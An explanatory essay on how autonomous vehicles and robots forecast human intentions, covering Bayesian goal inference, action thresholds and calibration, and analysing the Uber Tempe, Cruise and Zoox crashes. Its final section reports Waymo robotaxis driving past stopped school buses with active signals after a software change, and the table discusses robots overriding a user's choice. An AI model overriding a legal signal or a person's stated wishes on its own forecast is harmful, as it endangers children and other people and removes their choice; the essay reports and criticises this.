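# Should AI agents act on forecasts of what nearby people intend to do next?

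## How an agent forecasts what a person intends, and what it can do with the forecast

Self-driving cars, robots and digital assistants often act on a guess about what someone nearby will do next. A car slows because a pedestrian at the kerb seems about to cross. A robot arm brings a part to where a worker's hand is heading, and a phone assistant drafts a reply its owner didn't ask for. Each of these actions relies on an intention forecast, which is the probability that a person is trying to do a particular thing, estimated from their behaviour and surroundings.

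The main benefit of acting on such forecasts is time. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so a car that waits until a pedestrian steps onto the road has already used up much of its room to stop. In factories the benefit is smoother work. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, describe a robot that welds car parts as a person lays them out. The robot can wait for a command, wait for the parts, or work out which stage of the assembly the team has reached and where the next part will go. But the forecast may be wrong, and the machine then acts on something the person neither did nor said. How much harm this causes depends a good deal on what the machine does with the forecast. Braking for a pedestrian who stays put is a much less serious mistake than driving on towards one who steps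 out.

### Movement, intention and wish

A trajectory prediction estimates the paths a person may take over the next few seconds. If a woman at a bus stop steps off the kerb, the prediction might extend that step into the traffic lane, even though she may only be looking for her bus. *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to illustrate how software that works from movement alone can mistake a look down the road for the start of a crossing. An intention forecast would instead put a probability on each thing she might intend to do, such as crossing or waiting. What she would want the approaching car to do also matters. If she is waiting for a bus, she probably doesn't want every car to stop for her.

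People do not always act on their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. The entry also describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are plans. They involve a commitment that merely wanting something does not, but they are usually incomplete, and people can revise them. *PSI* (2021), which introduced a collection of filmed encounters between cars and pedestrians, makes a similar distinction. A pedestrian's general plan to cross usually stays the same throughout an encounter, while their intention for the next moment changes with the circumstances. A forecast can therefore be right about the plan but wrong about what the pedestrian will do in the next two seconds, which is what a car has to respond to.

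Pedestrians who intend to cross a road often do not cross in front of an approaching car. Rasouli and his co-workers filmed more than six hours of driving in downtown Toronto, then showed viewers short clips of 1,842 pedestrians and asked whether each one wanted to cross. By the current counts on the web page of York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset*, viewers judged that 1,413 of the pedestrians intended to cross, and 894 of those, or 63%, did not cross in front of the car. Many presumably let it pass first. Nobody asked the pedestrians themselves, so these judgements are onlookers' opinions. The viewers seem to have judged well, though, since only two people crossed without the viewers having judged that they meant to. But the viewers also had an arrow pointing at the right person and four seconds of frozen picture at each end of the clip, which a driver does not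 have.

Rasouli and Kotseruba found in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) that papers on "intention prediction" nearly always forecast actions rather than intentions. When they trained one neural network to forecast both, it got both right for 63% of the samples, only the action right for 23%, and only the intention right for 11%.

A person's preferences are even further removed from what a camera can record. Hoffman and colleagues note that a robot at a shared workbench may have to infer what its human partner would want it to do, and that researchers use the word "intention" for strategies, choices of object and preferences. A robot may correctly forecast that a worker is reaching for a screwdriver, but she may still prefer to pick it up herself rather than have the robot hand it to her.

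### Inferring a goal from a movement

Many systems forecast what a person intends through goal inference, which uses Bayes' rule after each observed movement to update the probability of every goal the person might have.

It starts from a prior, the probability of each goal before the movement. Designers can take this from the setting. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for instance, gives goals close to the person a higher prior than distant ones. Next comes the likelihood: how probable the observed movement would be if the person had that goal. The program multiplies prior by likelihood for each goal, then divides every product by their total so that the results add up to 100%. In symbols,

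P(goal | movement) = P(movement | goal) × P(goal) / P(movement),

where P(movement) is that total. The results, called posterior probabilities, serve as the prior when the next movement comes in.

Suppose a woman steps towards the road, and people who mean to cross are four times as likely to take that step as people who don't. If the probability that she means to cross was 50% before the step, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. If it was 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. The same step leads to different forecasts because the probability before it, called the prior, was different. The prior reflects the place and what other people tend to do there, so a forecast about her is partly a forecast about people in her position.

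The likelihoods have to come from somewhere too. A common source is the noisily rational model, which assumes that people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goals:

P(action | goal) is proportional to exp(β × value).

The value measures how well the action serves the goal. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), for example, bases this value on the distance between the person and the task. The parameter β (beta) sets how strongly the value affects the person's choice. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, whatever the goal. When β is large, the model puts nearly all the probability on the best action.

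The forecast depends heavily on β, which the designer picks. Suppose there are two actions, stepping towards the road and standing still. For someone who means to cross, the step is worth 1 more than standing still; for someone waiting for a bus, it is worth 1 less. With β at about 1.4, the person who means to cross steps forward 80% of the time and the person waiting does so 20% of the time, which is the fourfold ratio above. With β = 0 the ratio is one, and the step carries no information. With β = 3 the ratio is about 20, and the step raises a 10% prior to 69%, compared with 31% when β is about 1.4.

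One remedy is to estimate β from the person's behaviour. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, tried this with a small drone flying around a walking person. They treat β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person, not how sensible the person is, and update it with every step. In one scenario, the person swerves around a coffee spill that the drone's model does not include. Because her steps no longer fit a direct walk to her goal, the drone assigns more probability to low values of β. Its predictions of her position spread out, so it stays farther away from her. With β fixed, a robot can come dangerously close. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, update β and the goal together,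 125 times a second. The designer still has to list the possible goals, which in their running example are the items in a grocery store. If a shopper is looking for the exit and the exit is not on the list, Bayes' rule will divide all the probability among wrong goals, and a falling β may be the only sign that something is wrong.

The model's predictions also depend on how the options are listed, as *LESS is More* (2020) points out. If there are two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on each side, the model gives each a 50% chance. If the list has three near-identical routes on the right instead of one, the chance of going left drops to 25%, though nothing about the person has changed. It also treats errors as random deviations from the best action, but people make systematic errors, such as a tourist looking the wrong way before stepping into the road. *Modeling the Mistakes of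 Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) therefore represents mistaken goals, poor planning and slips of execution separately.

Learned neural predictors map observations such as gaze, position and traffic directly to probabilities or paths, without an explicit model of the person. They are trained on recordings of what people did. Hoffman and colleagues say these networks can capture more complex patterns than simple Bayesian methods, but warn that good data about people are hard to collect and that it may be impossible to tell why a large network produced a given forecast. With a Bayesian model, a designer can at least inspect the prior and β.

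*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that was right 88% of the time on one set of filmed encounters and 73% on a larger, more varied one. Even on the first set, it missed 16% of the cases marked as crossing. Prediction is harder when the car is moving fast. With the car standing still, the best crossing predictor that Rasouli and Kotseruba tested scored 0.95 out of 1 on average precision, which rewards ranking real crossers above everyone else. Above 30 km/h, it scored 0.16. Only 25 of the 692 samples in that group were crossings, which makes a high score harder to achieve, but a missed crossing also does the most damage in fast traffic.

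### How much confidence an action needs

Take a car with two options, braking and driving on, and let p be the probability that a pedestrian steps out. Braking for someone who stays put costs F, the price of a false alarm. Driving on when someone steps out costs M, the price of a miss. Assume, for simplicity, that braking averts the harm completely. The expected cost of braking is then (1 − p) × F, and that of driving on is p × M. Braking is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

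p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which acting on the forecast has a better expected result than not acting. If needless braking does 1 unit of harm and failing to brake does 500, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. The car should drive on only if the forecast probability that the person will stay put is at least about 99.8%.

Before the woman at the bus stop moved, her 10% prior probability of crossing was already fifty times the 0.2% threshold for braking. Her step raises that probability to 31%. The car should brake either way, so an error in the prior or in β does little harm. To justify driving on, the car would need evidence that brings the probability down to 0.2%. From a prior of 10%, that evidence would have to be about 56 times likelier from a person who stays put than from one about to cross, and from a prior of 50%, 500 times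 likelier. A posture or a glance is unlikely to be that informative. An agent therefore needs much less confidence in a forecast to add caution than to remove it.

The figure of 500 is an illustration, and the two-option calculation leaves things out. Easing off the accelerator is less disruptive than an emergency stop, which is a reason to do it at even lower probabilities. Hard braking can get the car hit from behind, which raises F. A car that stopped dead for every 0.2% chance would also make little headway on a busy street. Robot designers have accepted more risk to keep their robots moving. Fisac and colleagues let their drone follow plans with up to a 1% chance of collision, and Lu and colleagues have their route planner penalise positions where the chance reaches 10%. Under the formula, a 1% threshold treats a collision as 99 times as bad as giving way, and a 10% threshold treats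 it as nine times as bad. Those thresholds may be defensible for a small drone or an indoor robot, but they would be far too lax for a car.

An agent should also help only when the probability passes a threshold, usually a higher one. If fetching the wrong tool is three times as bad for a worker as fetching nothing when she wanted a tool, the robot should fetch a tool only when it is more than 75% likely that she wants it brought to her. That probability may be well below the probability that she is about to use the tool.

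### Calibration

How well a threshold works depends on the probabilities compared with it. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often events happen, so that events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy. If 5% of passers-by cross at a corner, a predictor that gave everyone a 5% chance of crossing would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish those who will cross from those who won't.

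A car deciding whether to drive on needs risk estimates that are well calibrated very close to zero, and the evidence there is not encouraging. *CoSel* (2026) compared predicted collision risks with outcomes in a driving simulation. The predictor overestimated risk in the middle of the range, where, with the help of roadside sensors, a predicted risk of 35% corresponded to contact in 24% of cases. But it underestimated the lowest risks. Of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero, 7.1% hit another road user when the car relied on its own sensors, and 2.4% did when it also had roadside sensors and plans shared by others. These are not crash rates, because the test ran constant-speed paths against recorded traffic that could not react. Still, 7.1% is about 35 times the threshold in the braking example, and a car following that rule would have driven on in all of these cases because the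 predicted risk was zero.

This pattern may be general. The 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* concludes that current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in novel, complex or interactive ones. A machine that takes fewer precautions when its forecasts are more certain would therefore tend to take too few in the harder scenes and more than it needs in familiar ones.

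Engineers can correct a finished predictor by adjusting its scores against data held back from training, as *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes. Ashayer and colleagues found that the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency fell from 31 to 19 percentage points on the more varied dataset but rose from 36 to 37 on the other. They attribute part of the gap to an uneven mix of cases, and a different scoring method shrinks it to 5 points or less. Even a gap that small is almost no evidence that a stated 0.2% is really 0.2%. To confirm that with 95% confidence, a tester would need roughly 1,500 independent cases with no events. Better calibration does seem useful for other probabilities. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) trained predictors of pedestrian movement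 to give more reliable confidence levels, which improved the performance of the planner, the part of a robot that chooses its next movements.

### What a machine can do with a forecast

| Use | Example | Cost of a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | A car slows for a pedestrian who may cross | Some lost time |
| Proceed | A car drives on because a pedestrian seems likely to wait | Possible injury |
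| Help | A robot fetches the tool a worker seems to need next | Wasted effort, or a robot in the way |
| Ask | An assistant checks whether its user wants a meeting moved | An interruption |
| Override | A robot arm moves to a different cup from the one its user steered it towards | The person loses the choice |

A 95% forecast can be ample for yielding but far too weak for proceeding, because yielding adds caution and proceeding removes it. An agent with time to wait for a reply can also ask, which the two-option calculation leaves out. If the agent is considering overriding what a person has said or signalled, it has to count those words or signals as evidence of what the person intends, and they are often the best evidence available. Its contrary forecast has to remain strong after that evidence is included.

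There are four main answers to whether machines should act on these forecasts. The first is to act on any forecast that is calibrated and meets the threshold for the action. The second is to plan for the worst case, choosing movements that stay safe for every behaviour within stated limits, however unlikely. The third is to ask people first. The fourth is to defer to what people say and use forecasts only when they have said nothing. A machine can combine these approaches. For example, a car might plan for the worst case outside a school and rely on calibrated forecasts on a motorway, where it has no time to ask.

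## Three robotaxi crashes traced to wrong forecasts

In three well-documented crashes, a self-driving car acted on a wrong forecast of what someone nearby would do. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car drove towards a pedestrian because its software did not predict that she would enter its lane, and it killed her. In San Francisco in 2022, a driverless Cruise taxi braked in the middle of a junction for a vehicle that it predicted would turn, but the vehicle went straight on and hit it. In Las Vegas in 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi steered to avoid a car that it predicted would pull out, but the car stopped and the two collided. Better forecasts would have helped in each case, and so would a plan that left the self-driving car able to avoid a crash if the forecast was wrong.

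### Tempe, 2018: no forecast that she would cross

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was walking her bicycle across North Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's self-driving software hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later reconstructed what the software had forecast at each moment. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a development system from 2018, so it doesn't show how robotaxis make forecasts now.

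The software first classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then assigned it a goal based largely on that class. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still project a pedestrian's path from her speed and direction, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

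The software predicted where an object would go by combining the goal with the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. If someone has just walked across one lane, that is good evidence that she means to cross the next. Without that evidence, the software relied on assumptions about what vehicles, bicycles or unknown objects usually do.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
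|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Along the left lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected her when the car was still more than 100 metres away, so the sensors gave enough warning. For the next four seconds, the software forecast either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel up the neighbouring lane. It did not forecast that she would enter the car's path until she had begun to step into it.

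Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, and had also limited how abruptly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within those limits. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and about 46 metres away at 2.5 seconds, when the software classified her as a bicycle travelling in the next lane. A correct forecast at either moment would have left room to stop, though only barely at 2.5 seconds.

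At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's lane, and steering around her was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed, and in such an emergency the software held back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path. It also gave the operator time to take over, although no alert told the operator that the pause had begun. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The software still could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

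Uber added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In April 2024, such braking led to two crashes involving Zoox test cars. One car braked hard for a cyclist alongside and the other because its software wrongly anticipated a collision, and a motorcycle ran into the back of each. Zoox recalled the software in March 2025, after a long exchange with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA then closed its investigation, citing Zoox data showing that these incidents stopped after an update.

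The risk of being hit from behind justifies a higher probability threshold for emergency braking, but Uber's rule prohibited braking for one second, however probable the hazard was. The rule applied only when a crash was too close for moderate braking to prevent, which is when missing a real hazard does the most harm. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also criticised the decision not to brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable, and concluded that this decision made testing on public roads more dangerous.

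The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, not the forecasts, as the probable cause. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The agency listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired and the state's weak oversight of testing.

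Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own emergency braking, another safeguard that could have made up for the wrong forecasts, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors and a steady walking pace. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency, so braking hard as soon as Uber's software detected it might still have saved her life.

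### San Francisco, 2022: braking for a turn that did not happen

The Cruise crash happened on 3 June 2022 during an unprotected left turn, meaning a turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which Cruise filed with NHTSA, an oncoming vehicle was doing about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns only, where the limit was 25 mph. After the robotaxi had started its turn, its software predicted that the vehicle would turn right into the robotaxi's path, and a safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to avoid a severe front-end collision. The vehicle then left the turn lane, carried straight on and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

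Cruise reasonably argued that a vehicle in a right-turn lane could be expected to turn right. But the vehicle's speed was evidence against a turn, because drivers usually slow down first. Cruise gave no probabilities in its filing, so suppose for illustration that 95% of drivers in that lane turn right, and that drivers going straight are five times as likely to be doing 40 mph there as drivers about to turn. Seeing the vehicle at 40 mph then cuts the odds of a turn from 19:1 to 19:5. A turn is still more likely, but the chance that the vehicle goes straight has risen from 5% to about 21%.

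Cruise said the car had to decide between two risks and chose the one with the least potential for a serious collision. The police considered the other vehicle the "party at most fault" because of its speed in the turn lane. But that doesn't show the forecast was good enough, because a robotaxi has to cope with drivers who speed or use the wrong lane. Cruise acknowledged that its software might not correctly predict such a driver's sudden change of path or react to it well enough.

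Cruise also stressed that this was the only such event in more than 123,560 unprotected left turns by its driverless cars. With only one event, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in several million. The total also includes turns in which nobody was speeding in the wrong lane, presumably nearly all of them. It therefore shows that this kind of crash was rare, but not how often the software avoided a crash when it encountered such a driver.

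Yielding usually causes only a short delay, but here it contributed to a crash. Whether braking is cautious depends on where the car will be if the forecast is wrong. A car that brakes before a crosswalk stops somewhere safe whether or not the pedestrian crosses, but one that brakes halfway through a left turn may stop in the path of an oncoming driver who goes straight.

### Las Vegas, 2025: steering around a car that stopped

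On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributed the problem to an "inaccurately confident prediction". When a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could predict with too much confidence that the car would keep going. The robotaxi might then plan its path around that forecast and be unable to respond in time.

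*Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) quotes a fuller account from the company's blog. The robotaxi predicted that the car would proceed, so it slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind the car. Instead, the car stopped in the shoulder lane to give way, and the robotaxi braked hard but too late to avoid a crash.

Zoox described the car as "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane in its blog post, but wrote about cars that creep forward in its recall report. The forecast was more reasonable if the car was approaching quickly, since its driver may well have been about to pull out. A driver who creeps forward is often checking whether the road is clear.

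A well-calibrated forecast of 80% is wrong one time in five, so a single crash can't show that a forecast was too confident. Outsiders have to rely on Zoox's account of whether this one was, because the company has the predictor's output and could rerun the scene in simulation.

Zoox found that the problem arose only above 40 mph. Stopping distance may be part of the reason, because a slower car can brake later and so has more time to detect a wrong forecast. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph but about 33 metres from 45 mph.

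### Planning for more than one future

Prediction software for self-driving cars commonly produces several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each path. *LookOut* (Cui, Casas and colleagues, 2021) describes a system from Uber's self-driving unit that does this for whole scenes. In tests, it predicted 15 versions of the next five seconds, each with its own probability. The paths within each version are consistent, so two cars at a merge don't both go first. The planner receives all 15 versions and has to choose one manoeuvre.

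The simplest approach is to plan for the most likely future and ignore the rest. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that many systems still do this even after generating several possible futures. If the scene then develops differently, the car may brake late or make an unsafe manoeuvre.

Researchers' scoring methods may have contributed to overconfidence in predictors. A widely used score measures how close the best of the predicted paths came to the real one. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which presents a large Waymo driving dataset, shows that simply offering more paths improves this score. The score also doesn't account for how much confidence was assigned to the wrong paths. The paper's preferred score penalises wrong paths that were given high confidence.

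An example similar to the Las Vegas crash shows why planning for the most likely future is dangerous. A robotaxi is travelling at 20 metres a second (about 45 mph) and is 45 metres from a driveway on its right, where a car is edging out. The predictor gives an 80% chance that the car pulls out and a 20% chance that it stops. The robotaxi can steer right to pass behind the car, keep going straight at full speed, or ease off for a second before deciding. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 and each delay a penalty of a few units.

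| First move | Cost if the car pulls out (80%) | Cost if it stops (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer right | 1 | 100 | 20.8 |
| Keep going | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Ease off, then decide | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |

A planner that considers only the most likely future compares the costs in the first column and steers right, which carries a 20% chance of a crash. If it considered both futures, it would slow down instead.

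Easing off is the better choice because the robotaxi can then stop if the car pulls out, or speed up again if the car stays put. If the robotaxi brakes gently for one second, at 3 metres per second squared, it covers 18.5 metres and has 26.5 metres left. Firm braking would then stop it in 24 metres. If it had kept its speed for that second, it would have 25 metres left and need 33 to stop.

With these costs, steering right has the lower expected cost only if the car is more than about 96% likely to pull out. Suppose the true probability is 80% but an overconfident predictor puts it at 99%. The expected cost of steering right then appears to be about 2, compared with 5 for easing off, so the planner steers right, the dangerous choice, even though it accounts for both possibilities.

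Contingency planning is meant to prevent such early commitments. The planner looks for a first move that is safe in every future on the list, then prepares a separate continuation for each one. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shared trunk that splits into branches. In the driveway example, easing off can be the trunk, with stopping and driving on as its two branches. Steering right can't be the trunk because it leaves no safe continuation if the car stops. A planner that requires a safe continuation for every listed future would reject it even if the predicted chance of a stop were 1%. *CogDrive* (2025) similarly combines a short emergency path that is safe for all the predicted behaviours with a longer plan for when it is clear which one is happening.

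Contingency planning is less cautious than worst-case planning. *RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a junction where an oncoming driver will either yield or turn aggressively across the self-driving car's path. A single plan that is safe in both cases has the car brake. Because the driver will do only one of these, a contingency planner has to cover both only until the driver's choice is clear.

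Cui and colleagues' planner is less strict about later dangers. It chooses the first move with the lowest total of two terms:

highest cost of the move in any listed future + Σ p(future) × cost of the best continuation in that future.

The first term ignores probabilities, so a collision during the first move counts in full however unlikely it is. The second term weights later collisions by their probability, even those that the first move made unavoidable. In the driveway example, steering right would cause a collision of that kind, because the robotaxi would still be about 25 metres from the car after the first second. An overconfident forecast could therefore still mislead this planner.

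In simulation, contingency planning did better than a planner that used the same forecasts but chose the one plan that scored best on average. Cui and colleagues took difficult scenarios from real driving and let the other road users react when the self-driving car departed from the recording. The car collided in 7.9% of runs with contingency planning, against 12.8% with the single plan. It also travelled farther, averaging 63 metres against 56, so caution alone doesn't explain the fewer collisions. The sample seems to have been small, though. All the collision percentages in the paper fit a total of 164 runs, which would make the difference 13 collisions against 21. When the researchers gave every future equal probability, collisions rose only to 9.2%, or about two more runs, so including the dangerous futures may matter more than estimating their probabilities accurately.

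Mustafa and colleagues point out that contingency planning assumes the other driver's intention will be clear by the time the branches split. If the car in the driveway is still creeping forward at that point, the robotaxi may take the wrong branch and crash. Their planner updates its probabilities as it tracks the other driver, because they consider the predictor's probabilities too poor to rely on alone. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) describes a method that lets the plan branch at several times, as each uncertainty resolves.

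The planner also needs a rule for when to treat an intention as settled. Zheng and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, treating a driver as committed to a manoeuvre once its probability passes 95%. They add that this rule is only as reliable as the predictor's calibration. If the predictor gives 99% when the correct probability is 80%, the planner would stop being cautious too soon.

Some planners are underconfident. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies in which robots were needlessly cautious, colliding much less often than their planners had allowed for. Too little confidence can also leave a robot frozen in place. The same paper reports that nobody has systematically compared predicted collision probabilities with actual collision rates while a robot is driving and reacting. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward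 Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* describes predictors as too certain in novel or interactive scenes. The three crashes fit that pattern but are weak evidence for it, because companies don't file recall reports about overconfident forecasts that did no harm.

Contingency planning might have prevented the Las Vegas crash if the robotaxi had slowed in its own lane early enough. In San Francisco, it would have had to start before the robotaxi committed to its turn, because halfway across there may have been no move that was safe whether the oncoming vehicle turned or went straight. Contingency planning would not have helped in Tempe, because none of the futures the software considered had the woman walking into the car's lane.

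### What the companies changed

Uber disclosed the most about its changes, as part of the NTSB's investigation. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, which should have improved its forecasts. The other changes limited the harm that a wrong forecast could do. Uber removed action suppression, let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

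Uber's new software, when run on the crash data, recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It forecast that she would cross, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. But Uber ran this test itself, on the crash that had prompted the changes, so the result shows little about how the software would handle other pedestrians. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after dropping the one-second pause. By then its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the report is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

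Cruise first stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area they drove in. On 6 July 2022 it updated the software on all 80 affected vehicles, then gradually allowed the turns again. It said the update improved predictions in conditions like those of the crash, and that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. It didn't explain how the predictions had changed.

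Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the crash. Two days later it put them back on the road where speeds stayed below 40 mph, and by 17 April, nine days after the crash, it had updated all its vehicles and resumed service everywhere. The recall covered 270 vehicles. Zoox wrote only that the update addressed the problem. The update may have made the predictor less confident, made the planner consider more futures, or added a special rule for cars in driveways. These changes would have very different effects in other situations, such as when a cyclist wobbles towards the lane and then straightens up.

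Cruise and Waymo have also recalled software over errors about vehicles' motion rather than drivers' intentions. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software assumed that the bus's front section, hidden behind the rear section, was still moving forward, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other because their software mispredicted how it would move while a tow truck pulled it backwards at an angle, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

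Cruise updated the affected software in 300 vehicles within two days of hitting the bus. Waymo updated 444 cars between 20 December and 12 January. Neither company described what it changed. Errors like these should be easier to fix for good than errors about what a driver intends, because the way the parts of a bus are joined limits how it can move, while a driver waiting to pull out can still change her mind.

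Outsiders can do little to check any of these fixes. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the United States has no federal performance standards for self-driving cars, so developers largely decide when their own cars are safe enough. Zoox published its framework for that decision in August 2026, the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. A framework can show how a company reached its decision, but confirming that a failure as rare as one in 123,560 turns is gone would take far more driving than these companies could do in the few days or weeks they took to release their fixes.

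## Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them while their red lights were flashing or their stop arms were out. A stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus to make drivers wait while children get on or off. Waymo traced the behaviour to a change in how its software forecast what other road users intended to do. Here the cars should have waited whatever the software forecast, though a better forecast might also have prevented these incidents, as it might have prevented the crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Las Vegas.

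### The fault in the August 2025 software

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. For example, a robotaxi should move if it is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA on 10 December, explains how this feature went wrong. Waymo already had the feature when, on 20 August, it released software with a different method for predicting what other road users intend to do. It installed that software widely in mid-September.

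With the new forecasts, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus's signals still required it to wait. Waymo did not say what the new method predicted in these encounters. Presumably it overestimated how likely the bus was to move.

The first case Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on before the stop arm had folded back. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, describes a more alarming incident in Atlanta the same day. A Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side. Waymo's recall report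 does not mention Atlanta, so these may be separate events.

The fault affected 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked it to 12 traffic citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, but no collisions. In October its engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often, and found the cause. The company installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case, so the recall in December took no cars off the road.

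The count of twelve is probably too low, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report, and thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, attributes the concentration of reports in Austin, Texas, mainly to the cameras on that city's school buses.

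Waymo's system passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, before the August release. Koopman points out that if the failures were new, a good record with older software did not predict them. New forecasts were enough to make the old rule about priority vehicles dangerous, without any change to the rule itself. Regression testing, which reruns old scenarios on each new release, is one way to catch such effects.

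### An inferred wish against a signal

The Cruise taxi's braking in San Francisco would have made sense if its forecast had been right. At a stopped school bus, a correct forecast would not have excused the car. Even if the bus driver was impatient to leave, the law required the car to wait, because the signal protects children who may be crossing. The driver's impatience is poor evidence about whether a child is about to cross, so a 99% chance that the driver wants to leave does not imply a 99% chance that nobody will step out from in front of the bus.

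To handle such a conflict, a planner can weigh the expected harm of blocking the bus against that of passing it, but then a sufficiently confident forecast can outweigh the signal. It can instead rank the two options and consider getting out of the way only when no signal requires it to stay. Waymo's remedy is a ranking. Its cars no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals, so an overconfident forecast about the bus should make no difference. The same release included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which makes it hard to tell how much the ranking achieved by itself.

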